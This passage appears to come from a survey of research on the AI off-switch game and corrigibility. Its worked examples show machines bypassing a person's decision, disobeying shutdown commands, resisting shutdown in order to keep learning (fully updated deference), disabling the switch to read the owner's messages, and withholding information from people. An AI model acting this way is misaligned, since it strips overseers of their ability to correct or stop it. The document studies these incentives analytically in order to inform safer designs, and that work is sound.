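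For a noisily rational person, E[π′] equals the average of π(1 − π), divided by β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to allow or stop the plan, and close to zero when the machine can predict her decision. So the machine has little reason to wait if she nearly always makes the same decision, or if β is large and her decisions depend little on the plan. If E[π′] is negative, meaning that on average she is less likely to allow better plans, the machine never waits.

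A machine does not always override a person who might make mistakes. If μ is zero, the second term disappears, and waiting for a noisily rational person is best no matter how uncertain the machine is or how noisy she is, as long as her decisions have some connection with *U*. If μ is negative and she is too unreliable, the machine switches itself off. For example, a car that calculates that stopping is probably better would stop without consulting the toddler.

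If the machine has no uncertainty, the first term is zero and only the loss from overrides remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* illustrates this with 1,000 simulations in which a machine estimated a person's utility from 30 of her noisy choices. When the machine kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred to her. Three methods that tracked the remaining uncertainty led to similar decisions, even though some were cruder than others. The authors conclude that a rough measure of uncertainty is better than none.

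### What extra deference costs

Uncertainty makes a machine more willing to wait, so a designer might want to add as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer programming a machine for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the machine's action, and the machine will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She can make the machine more deferential by programming it to treat that signal as less reliable than it is.

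They calculated that the customer's average utility is highest when the machine is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Uncertainty beyond that level further strengthens the machine's incentive to wait but lowers the customer's average utility.

In the newspaper example, suppose the owner is wrong one time in ten, and the evidence justifies 99% confidence that the papers are rubbish. Acting is worth 9.6, while waiting is worth 8.9 because the owner will sometimes stop the machine from doing something useful. The machine should therefore act, but it will wait if its designer has made it only 80% confident. The extra waiting would do no harm if the owner never made mistakes.

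Too much confidence can do more damage than too little. If the evidence justifies 80% and the machine is 99% confident, it acts, which is worth 2, when waiting would have been worth 6.6. The loss is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for the machine that was too cautious. These figures depend on the assumption that a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, but that is true of many decisions people would want a veto over.

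Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that giving the machine a certain minimum incentive to wait leads to a larger drop in value when it has more actions to choose from. A likely reason is that the person can only accept or reject what the machine proposes. A machine with one possible action can propose it while knowing very little about her preferences, but a machine with a hundred has to know enough to pick a good one, because the off switch can't improve a poor proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* similarly makes calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, a condition for deference.

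Milli and colleagues found the same trade-off in a game with many rounds. In each round, the person gives the machine an order, and the machine decides whether to obey. The machine learns about her preferences from her orders and, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, can overrule her decision after she makes it. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a machine that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that follows every order.

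In their simulations, the person was noisily rational and had ten actions to choose from in each round. As the machine learned her preferences, it obeyed her less and earned more for her than a machine that always obeyed. Eventually it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more mistakes she made, the more she eventually gained from the machine's disobedience, but the longer this took, because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

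Filan worried that calculated deference, in which a machine works out whether a person's attempt to stop it is informative enough to respect, would be brittle if the machine was wrong about what he wanted, especially where mistakes can't be undone. He said he would prefer a machine that did as he asked even when it thought he was wrong. Hadfield-Menell agreed that there was a puzzle. He said calculated deference is bound to come out ahead in the model, because it is the best possible policy there and is being compared with one that may not be. By that standard nobody should want an off switch that always works, yet people do seem to want one. His explanation is that the calculation can be trusted only when the machine's picture of what people care about leaves out nothing important.

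That is a strong condition. The toddler example makes it look easier to meet than it is, because everyone agrees that toddlers make poor decisions about cars. The formula distinguishes toddlers from adults only by the machine's estimate of how often the person is wrong, so a machine that underestimates an adult will treat her like a toddler. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure machines err on the side of obedience.

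A designer can also drop the calculation and rank deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes such a machine. It waits for any *p*-rational person, however low *p* is, so it would wait for the toddler too.

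## When the machine knows something the person does not

The toddler in the self-driving car makes bad decisions because of poor reasoning, but an adult who reasons perfectly can also make them if the machine knows something she doesn't. Theorem 1 excludes this possibility because it assumes that the person knows *U*, the value of the machine's plan to her. That assumption is reasonable when the plan concerns a pile of old newspapers, but less so when the machine has read thousands of files she has never opened.

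*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Russell co-wrote both this paper and the original study. The moves are the same and the two players still share a payoff, but that payoff now depends on facts that each player may only partly know. The person is perfectly rational, meaning she makes the best decision her information allows. In the original game she knew *U*, so her decision was also right every time.

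A policy is a rule for what a player does after each thing it might observe. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for the machine and one for the person, that earns the highest average payoff. They find that in some games, the machine's policy in the best pair includes bypassing the person.

### The File Deletion Game

A person wants to delete some files and asks a machine to write the code. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. She knows which, but the machine doesn't. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The machine knows which kind it has written, but she doesn't. Running the code has these payoffs:

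| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code fails on version 2.0 without doing much damage. Working code is worth more on version 2.0 because that version is faster. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the person presses the switch. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so she allows the code. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

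Each of those decisions is the best she can make, but for legacy code both are wrong. She stops it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. If the machine has written legacy code, waiting is therefore worth −0.5 on average. Running the code at once is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so Δ, the incentive to wait, is −1.5. With modern code, her decisions are right on both versions. Waiting is worth 2.5 and running the code at once is worth 0, so Δ is 2.5.

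The machine's best policy is to run legacy code at once and wait when the code is modern. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The table compares this policy with some alternatives.

| What the machine does | The person's best response | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts at once | She has no say | 0.5 |
| Waits with legacy code, runs modern code at once | Allows on 1.0, presses on 2.0 | 0.75 |
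| Always waits | Presses on 1.0, allows on 2.0 | 1 |
| Switches itself off with legacy code, waits with modern code | Presses on 1.0, allows on 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Runs legacy code at once, waits with modern code | Presses on 1.0, allows on 2.0 | 1.75 |

In the original game, the machine waited for the person's decision because it was uncertain and she was perfectly rational. In this version, it also knows when her decision is likely to be wrong.

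### When one player has nothing to add

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it reveals nothing about the relevant facts beyond what the other player's observation reveals. They show in Proposition 4.3 that if the machine's observation is redundant, at least one of the best pairs of policies has the machine always wait, and if the person's observation is redundant, at least one has the machine never wait.

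This result is more general than Theorem 1 because neither player has to know everything. Suppose the person can read an error log clearly, the machine has only a blurred copy, and neither knows whether the disk is about to fail. The machine can leave the decision to her because its copy contains nothing useful that she can't already see.

The argument starts with a machine that can read the log as clearly as she can. She can then make any decision it could, so always waiting is among its best policies. Making the machine's copy less clear can't raise the highest payoff the two can reach. It also doesn't change what always waiting earns, because her decisions never depended on what the machine saw. Always waiting is therefore still among the best policies.

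If the person is redundant, meaning the machine knows everything she knows, the machine can work out what she would decide and do it without asking. If the machine in the File Deletion Game could look up the version number, it would run the code only when the code matched that version, and it would earn 2, the highest possible payoff.

But that machine could get the same payoff of 2 without bypassing her. It could switch itself off when the code didn't match and ask for permission when it matched, and she could approve every request. She would then keep a working switch in case the machine malfunctioned, a possibility the game leaves out.

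Garber and colleagues expect that a machine powerful enough to be hard to shut down will observe more than people do, because it will have more sensors and compute faster. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later study of when people should step in, calls their finding directly relevant to overseers who are less capable than the machine. *The Veto Variable* highlights a related warning in the original study that a machine with another way to get the person's information may prefer to disable the switch, get that information and then decide. But technical knowledge alone does not make the person redundant, because the machine would also have to know her preferences, which are part of what she observes.

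### Why better information can reduce waiting

Since a machine can always wait for a person who knows everything it knows, giving her more information might seem certain to make it wait more. Garber and colleagues show that this is false with a variant of their game. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
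|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the machine again sees only the type of code, and the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3) / 4 = −0.75 on average, so she presses the switch. If it is 2, she allows the code. The machine does best by always waiting, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

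If she can see the whole version number, she can allow code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average, and still stop it on version 1.0. This helps with type B, because she lets through another +3 and still blocks the −5, but it hurts with type A, because she now lets through the −2 and still blocks the +1. The value of waiting with type A falls from 1 to 1/3. Running it at once is still worth 2/3, so the machine now runs type A at once and waits only with type B. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

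A machine that still always waited would earn 7/6 with the better-informed person. So half of the improvement from 1 to 4/3 comes from her better decisions alone, and the machine needs to bypass her only for the other half.

A machine can also wait less when it has less information. In an example from the full version of the study, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine offers to fix a programmer's bugs but may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. Her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

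| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A novice always allows the fix and an expert always stops it. If the machine can tell whether there are few, some, or many bugs, it waits for the person's decision unless there are many, when even an expert would benefit from the fix. The average payoff is 11/6. If the machine can't tell "some" from "many", acting in those cases is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 1.75, so it waits only when there are few bugs. The average payoff falls to 5/3. A designer who hid this difference from the machine to make it more deferential would make it defer less often and lower the average payoff.

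Good's theorem carries over to two players, in that more information never lowers the highest payoff they can reach, provided that the less informed version only adds noise to what each player sees and tells neither of them about the other's observation. The result can fail otherwise. Suppose somebody tosses two coins, and the machine's action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one coin, the best average payoff is 0.75. If the machine sees neither coin and the person learns only whether they differ, the best average payoff is 1, and the machine always waits. The payoff is higher even though the players know less in total, because the person knows what she needs for the decision.

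### Waiting as a signal

In the File Deletion Game, the machine waits only when the code is modern. A person who knows this policy can therefore infer from the machine's request that the code is modern. If the machine always waited, she could infer nothing about the code from its request.

That inference doesn't change her decision in the File Deletion Game, since she would press the off switch on version 1.0 and allow the action on version 2.0 anyway. Garber and colleagues also studied a person who never draws such inferences and judges every request only by what she has observed. With this person, the best policies stay the same in the three-version and bug examples, so signalling can't be the only reason that better information sometimes leads to less waiting.

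It can matter a great deal elsewhere, as another of their examples shows. Each of the six cases is equally likely:

| What the person can see | The machine sees A | The machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

A person who ignores the signal switches the machine off in situation 2, because the action's average value there is −0.5. The machine's best response is to wait every time, which earns 1/3. If she could tell only whether she was in situation 3, she would allow the action in the other two, where its combined average is +0.25. The machine would then wait when it saw A and switch itself off when it saw B, which earns 1/2, so she would do better with less detail. If she understood that the machine waited only when it saw A, she could have all the detail and still earn 1/2.

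A machine serving someone who misses the signal might therefore have a reason to keep information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when she plays optimally and an otherwise equivalent action would not interfere.

A person who misses a signal can also allow harm that the machine foresaw. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this and puts the risk at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

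If the operator treats a request for oversight as routine, she lets the robot continue. The robot can predict this, and asking has a slight downside, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it at once. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. A robot that could also switch itself off might avoid the accident, although it isn't sure how much this operator minds a fallen stack. Over repeated rounds, she may learn from the accidents or come to understand the requests.

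### When the machine can send a message

The person can't see the code, but in the File Deletion Game the machine can solve this completely by telling her about it. The machine reports whether the code is legacy or modern, she allows the action only on the matching version, and the payoff is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting is among its best policies. In their model, sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff, and neither player has a reason to lie because they share the same payoff.

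If the person can tell the machine everything she has observed, the machine can do equally well without ever waiting. In the File Deletion Game, she would tell it the version number and it would decide for itself. The payoff is again 2, so a designer who prefers the person to have the final say can give it to her without lowering the payoff, provided that the machine can tell her what it has found.

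Partial communication is less predictable. In another of their examples, the machine finds A or B a quarter of the time each and C half the time, while the person observes one of four equally likely facts:

| The person's fact | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | +2 |
| 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

With no messages, the machine always waits. The person allows the action only when she has observed fact 4, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two messages, the machine can use one for A and the other for B, where confusing them could reduce the payoff by 40, and act at once when it finds C, where mistakes reduce it little. The average payoff rises to 9.75, but the machine waits only half the time. With a third message for C, it can always wait again, and the average payoff rises to 10.25. If A and B are rarer and their payoffs correspondingly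 larger, the machine with two messages may hardly ever wait.

Garber and colleagues present this as a case where an extra message makes the machine wait less under the best policies. In their game, though, the machine with two messages can also earn 9.75 by always waiting, if it uses the same message for A and C, so it can do equally well without bypassing the person. If the +2 in the table is raised to +3, waiting half the time earns 9.875, while always waiting still earns 9.75. Without messages, always waiting remains best, so their conclusion holds for the altered game.

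Messages from the person can instead make the machine wait more often. In one example, it waits 20% of the time when she can't send anything and 40% of the time when she can send one of two messages. The payoff also rises from 1 to 1.3, because the machine learns from her message when her decision would be useful.

### Whether bypassing the person harms her

By definition, the best pair of policies earns the person the highest average payoff. In the File Deletion Game, she gets 1.75 with a machine that sometimes bypasses her and 1 with one that always waits. If someone explained the game to her beforehand, she would choose the machine that bypasses her, so it is fair to ask why anyone should object to it.

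Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that leaving shutdown to people works only if they can judge when it is needed and will then do it. They may find the system hard to assess, or be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. The person in the File Deletion Game would act on her judgment, but she lacks the information to judge well.

Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to understand a machine's incentives whether shutdown is good or bad. They also argue that the payoff function, which the players try to maximise, may not capture everything the person wants. Most mathematical forms of such functions can't express some of people's more complicated preferences. A machine that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff could then be acting against the person's wishes.

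For example, suppose she wants a say in what runs on her computer, and loses an amount *c* each time the machine runs code without asking. It does so half the time, so her true average payoff is 1.75 − *c*/2. If *c* is more than 1.5, she would be better off with a machine that always waits. But the machine's payoff table doesn't include *c*, so it still runs code without asking.

A designer who knew about *c* could add it to the table, so the reply matters most for preferences that nobody has thought to include. In the original game, a perfectly rational person could protect those preferences herself, because the machine waited for her decision and she based it on what she actually wanted. When the machine has private information, she loses some of that protection, because the machine makes some decisions using only its own payoff function.

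That is a reason to value deference beyond its payoff in the model. Neth calls deference a plausible minimum for preventing harm, but accepts that it does not ensure good results. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent in a version of this game, so a machine can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still leave the person worse off on average, or violate them and still benefit her. Nayebi's design, which puts obedience first, has the machine wait regardless of what each player knows.

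The objection is correct within the game, because bypassing the person raises her average payoff. Whether a designer should allow it depends on how far they trust the payoff function and how much payoff would be lost if the machine always waited for her. In the File Deletion Game, that loss is 0.75 if the machine can't describe its code and zero if it can, so improving its explanations is a better first step than letting it bypass her.

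Garber and colleagues assume that the game lasts one round, that both players have exactly the same payoff, that the person is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty. They study only the best policies, which a real learning algorithm may fail to find. The full version proves that finding them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large game. The examples prove that better information or an extra message can reduce waiting, but they leave open how often this happens in practice.

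## When asking is costly or the machine's beliefs about people are wrong

In the games described so far, asking the person takes no time or effort. In practice she has to stop what she is doing, read the proposal and think about it, and the machine does nothing useful until she answers. If all this reduces utility by *c*, the machine does better to wait only when Δ is greater than *c*.

When the machine in the study is 80% confident that the newspapers are rubbish, Δ is 6, so it asks unless the interruption would lose 6 or more. At 99% confidence, Δ is 0.3, so the machine throws the papers out without asking if the interruption would lose 0.5. If a mistake would lose 300 instead of 30, Δ at 99% confidence rises to 3, and the machine asks despite the same interruption.

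If the machine's beliefs are accurate, it is right not to ask her, since asking would gain only 0.3. But if it is overconfident and the evidence supports only 80% confidence, it gives up a benefit of 6 to save her 0.5.

A designer could also penalise the machine for disabling its switch, a variant that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work. If the penalty for bypassing the owner is *k*, the machine that is 99% confident waits whenever *c* is below 0.3 + *k*. This fix is simple, but it covers only the kinds of bypassing that the designer thought to penalise. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in penalties for deception.

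### Many decisions instead of one

Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, study a machine that has many decisions to make. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the older name for assistance games. Freedman and Gleave drop the off-switch game's assumptions that it lasts one round, that the person is rational and that answering is no burden to her. In their version the person cannot force the machine off, so the machine also chooses how to respond to her command.

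Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the machine has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply, because the action would have lost 1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to learn from her answer that the first action is bad, disobey the order to shut down, and propose the other action, which could earn as much as 99.

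Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, which is to tell the machine to stay on without taking the action. A rational person who knows that the machine can still be useful will now choose that answer. If she tells it to shut down instead, the machine can infer that it has nothing to gain by staying on.

The other two changes are harder to deal with together. A proposal may now be a plan covering many rounds, and people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions. The machine could ask about one small action at a time, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds. The household robot that Freedman and Gleave describe asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a sofa cushion, so it would do very little harm but nobody would want it.

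Suppose the study contains a hundred piles of paper, the machine is 99% confident about each, and each question lowers the payoff by 0.5. Asking about every pile then gains 30 and loses 50. If the owner could instead check one list of all hundred piles, at a loss of 5, asking would be worthwhile again, provided she read the list as carefully as she would have answered the separate questions. Small questions can also be hard to answer. A commenter on the post points out that a person who approved every bit a machine sent over an internet connection would have no idea what she was approving.

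Freedman and Gleave conclude that corrigibility may be a matter of degree. The disobedient machines in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. A machine that handles minor matters alone but shuts down on command might be good enough. This standard is reasonable for mugs and cushions, but it relies on the machine to recognise which matters are minor.

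Tong calculates when a machine should ask despite the loss that asking causes. In the warehouse example, a request causes a loss of 100, and the retrieval would cause a loss of 840 for an operator who cares about fallen stock. Once the robot has found the broken bracket, it should ask if the probability that she is such an operator is above 100/840, or about 12%. The robot's estimate is 50%. Asking helps only if she takes the request as a warning, and she would learn to ignore requests if the robot asked about every mug. Tong therefore recommends making requests credible, for example by keeping them rare enough that each one is informative.

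Designers can also let the machine learn when asking is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* includes penalties for asking and overseeing in a shared reward, and two language models trained on it learned to ask and to oversee mainly at risky steps.

### Learning what the person wants from another source

In the original model, the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a machine with another source might prefer to bypass her.

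Suppose the machine in the study could read the owner's messages and find out for certain whether she wants the newspapers. It would throw them out only if they were rubbish, which is worth 8 on average. Waiting for an owner who always answers correctly is also worth 8, so the machine gains nothing by bypassing her. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is worth only 6.6. The machine can then gain 1.4 by disabling the switch, so that she can't stop it by mistake, and reading her messages.

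This machine has the level of uncertainty recommended in the theory, and it has an incentive to learn what its owner prefers. It loses its incentive to wait because it can get better information from another source. A designer could block its access to the messages, but a useful assistant will usually have many other ways to learn about the person it works for.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, extends this objection to everything a machine could ever learn about people. Its example is a machine with three equally likely candidate utility functions. The machine starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that the first candidate is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely.

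Suppose the machine in this example achieves 100 by pursuing the correct candidate, 0 by pursuing the wrong one and 50 by compromising between them. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they value without it and achieve 70. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing or compromising, each of which achieves 50 on average. People are less capable than the machine here, but they know which candidate is correct, so the machine has a reason to let them take over.

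Arbital then adds an option in which the machine avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which candidate is correct, and pursues that one. This option is worth 100, which is 30 more than shutting down now. If the machine can foresee that it will learn the answer, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. The original game leaves this option out because the game ends as soon as the person presses the switch.

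A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it cannot learn what people value by watching them. But a press of the shutdown button is evidence only if people's behavior reflects their values, and in that case the machine can also learn from the rest of their behavior. If no observation could settle the question, the machine would average over the remaining possible answers and act as if it were certain of the average.

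The consequences depend on what the machine ends up believing. If it has learned what people value, it achieves 100 for them instead of 70, and they have little reason to want it off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example of the other case, a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It doesn't know the color, so when people object to the paperclips, it asks which color they like, learns that it is red, and continues with red paperclips. It is uncertain about the wrong thing, like the machine that could not decide between opiates and stimulants.

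The same blog post reports an exchange about this argument between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Russell replied that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given every better goal a probability of zero. He also argued that continuing to observe people is an action, so the machine has a reason to ask about that too unless it is sure that observing them is harmless. He added that if the machine's final goal differed from people's by 0.1%, they would still get at least 99.9% of the available value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

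Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. If the programmers had left out one necessary line, the machine would not let them add it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

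Russell's point about asking permission to observe follows from Theorem 1 if people are good judges of the goal the machine is learning. In the paperclip case, they are judging something other than that goal, so their objection is a mistake by the machine's standard. His 99.9% figure depends on a small error in the goal causing only a small loss, which may not hold when the goal leaves something out, as Alice's instructions left out lava.

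Russell has a stronger case when he says that a method for learning values is progress over writing them down by hand. He compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly simpler than a full description of human values. Uncertainty may therefore help designers give a machine the right goal, but it does not give them a dependable way to stop the machine if they get the goal wrong.

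To provide that, the machine would have to believe that its conclusions about the goal will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people want it off. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the fatal one. Arbital offers the comparison as a direction for research, not as a solution.

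### An error in the machine's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can make a machine ignore people. In one example, a machine can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers get a sign wrong when they enter this formula, so that the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

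The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and tries to infer it from the person's orders. But its formula values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that plan whatever it learns about θ. The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the person does.

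Letting the person issue a shutdown command makes no difference if the machine decides whether to follow it. The faulty formula values continuing at 2 or more and shutting down at 0, which implies that no rational person would want the machine off. Since the machine also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational, it has to treat her command as one of her rare mistakes.

Carey then programs the machine to obey the command without evaluating it. The person can now order the safe plan and shut the machine down if it disobeys. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

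This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works, because a faulty machine that knows how to avoid them will do so. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because working machines then shut down too and nobody benefits. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the machine expects to get by continuing from the point where the command can reach it. This works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the machine can reuse the parts of its shutdown button.

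Carey's example violates the assumption that the machine's model includes the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed the effects of such errors as a question for future work. Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the machine obeys every order for a trial period, then tests how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey replies that the error might be in how the machine represents its own actions. If it cannot distinguish shutting down from some harmful action, it will record both under one label, predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the harmful action every time.

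Another fix, suggested in the comments on Freedman and Gleave's post, is to keep the machine uncertain about how people make decisions as well as what they want. This would help if the true account of how people decide were among those the machine considered. Carey doubts that designers can rely on this, because no machine can reason about every possible world and set of values, and the shortcuts it uses instead may contain errors.

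His own proposal is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify its code. The rest of the system should meet three conditions, even if its goal, its starting beliefs or its list of actions is wrong:

- The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The system has some small incentive to keep it.

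This safeguard can have bugs too, but a small module is easier to check than everything a machine believes about people. However, only the first condition is mainly a matter of good engineering. The other two restate much of the shutdown problem for a machine whose goal may be wrong. Carey thought such systems were feasible but did not build one.

### What the proof assumes about the machine's reasoning

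Neth argues that deference is not guaranteed even if the programmers make no such mistakes. He questions three assumptions: that the machine has perfect access to the person's preferences, that it is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, and that it maximises expected utility.

He tests the first with the hotel booking whose value to the user lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Let ε be the probability that the answer the assistant receives does not match what she prefers. Asking is then worth

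0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

and the assistant books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The user need not have reasoned badly. The assistant may have misheard her, or she may have lied about what she wants, perhaps even to herself.

If ε is 2%, deferring to her answer is worth about 39.7. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after a "no", so an assistant that hears her answer and then chooses freely will book either way. That option is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once.

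Better design can fix part of this problem. If the assistant mishears 2% of answers at random, it can ask twice and act only when the two answers match, which cuts the error to about 0.04%. Asking twice would not help a user who is deceiving herself, because she would give the same wrong answer both times. Neth also rejects programming the assistant to assume that people always reveal their true preferences, since a machine with such a poor understanding of people would be bad at many of its tasks.

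The second assumption concerns conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities. When an agent that follows this rule learns new evidence, it gives each claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true. Neth points out that conditionalizing is NP-hard in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. A sophisticated machine would also assign some probability to its hardware or software failing.

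Suppose that in the newspaper example the machine hears the owner's answer and then makes the final choice itself. If it misinterprets her answer with probability *r*, listening is worth 8 − 14*r*, which is the formula for an owner who makes mistakes, with the machine's error rate in place of hers. A machine that is 99% confident will therefore prefer not to listen if it expects to misinterpret her more than about 3% of the time.

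Designers might also have good reasons to drop the third assumption. They may want a machine that is especially cautious about the worst case, or one that can work with a range of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for a single probability. Both kinds may refuse free information, and a referee suggested that designers could choose not to build them. Neth calls this reasonable but says it has a drawback, because many people are cautious in these ways and may want machines that share their caution. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) relaxes several standard assumptions of expected utility theory and still concludes that a system must represent uncertainty in order to defer. It also argues that a machine can arrive at imprecise beliefs using ordinary, precise methods of learning.

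One defense of the Berkeley result is that a machine should not follow an answer it has good reason to think is wrong. Neth agrees if the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to free designers from having to specify a machine's goal correctly, and correct starting beliefs about people's preferences are presumably just as hard to specify. In his example, a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it recognized how much people might mind, even a small chance that they did would make asking worthwhile. Because it underestimates that loss, it goes ahead without asking.

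Neth accepts that a machine might defer almost all the time, but says this is not enough for the provably beneficial AI that Russell hopes for. In his view, interesting proofs require strong assumptions that may not hold for real machines, and very little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more machines. He leaves open whether a useful middle ground exists.

### Several machines

A machine that would wait if alone may act when other machines are involved. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can act, wait for its own government or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

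| | B acts | B waits | B switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches itself off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The game has two Nash equilibria, in which neither machine can do better by changing only its own choice. Either both wait or both act. Both do better if they both wait, but a machine that expects the other to act will act too.

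Adding a bonus of more than 1 to the payoff for waiting can fix this problem, because waiting would then be each machine's best choice whatever the other did. However, both countries would have to build the bonus into their systems, and each would have to trust that the other had done so.

The cable example is only an illustration, since its machines have competing interests. In the paper's theorems, everyone receives the same payoff, although the machines may disagree about what it will be. Agrawal and colleagues start with a useful simplification of the single-machine result. If the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the person is noisily rational with error parameter β, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

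|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

This matches the choices calculated earlier for a noisily rational person.

The researchers prove that a machine that would wait alone also waits in a group of any size, whatever the others do, if the effects of the machines' actions simply add together. This is because the other machines' actions change the value of all its options by the same amount.

It can fail when the actions interact. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and each of two machines expects its own action to be worth 0.4. Either would wait if it were alone. Now suppose doing both actions is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the first machine is going to act, the second machine's action adds 0.55 on average, which is over the limit, so the second machine acts too. The same reasoning applies to the first machine if the second is going to act, so both acting is an equilibrium.

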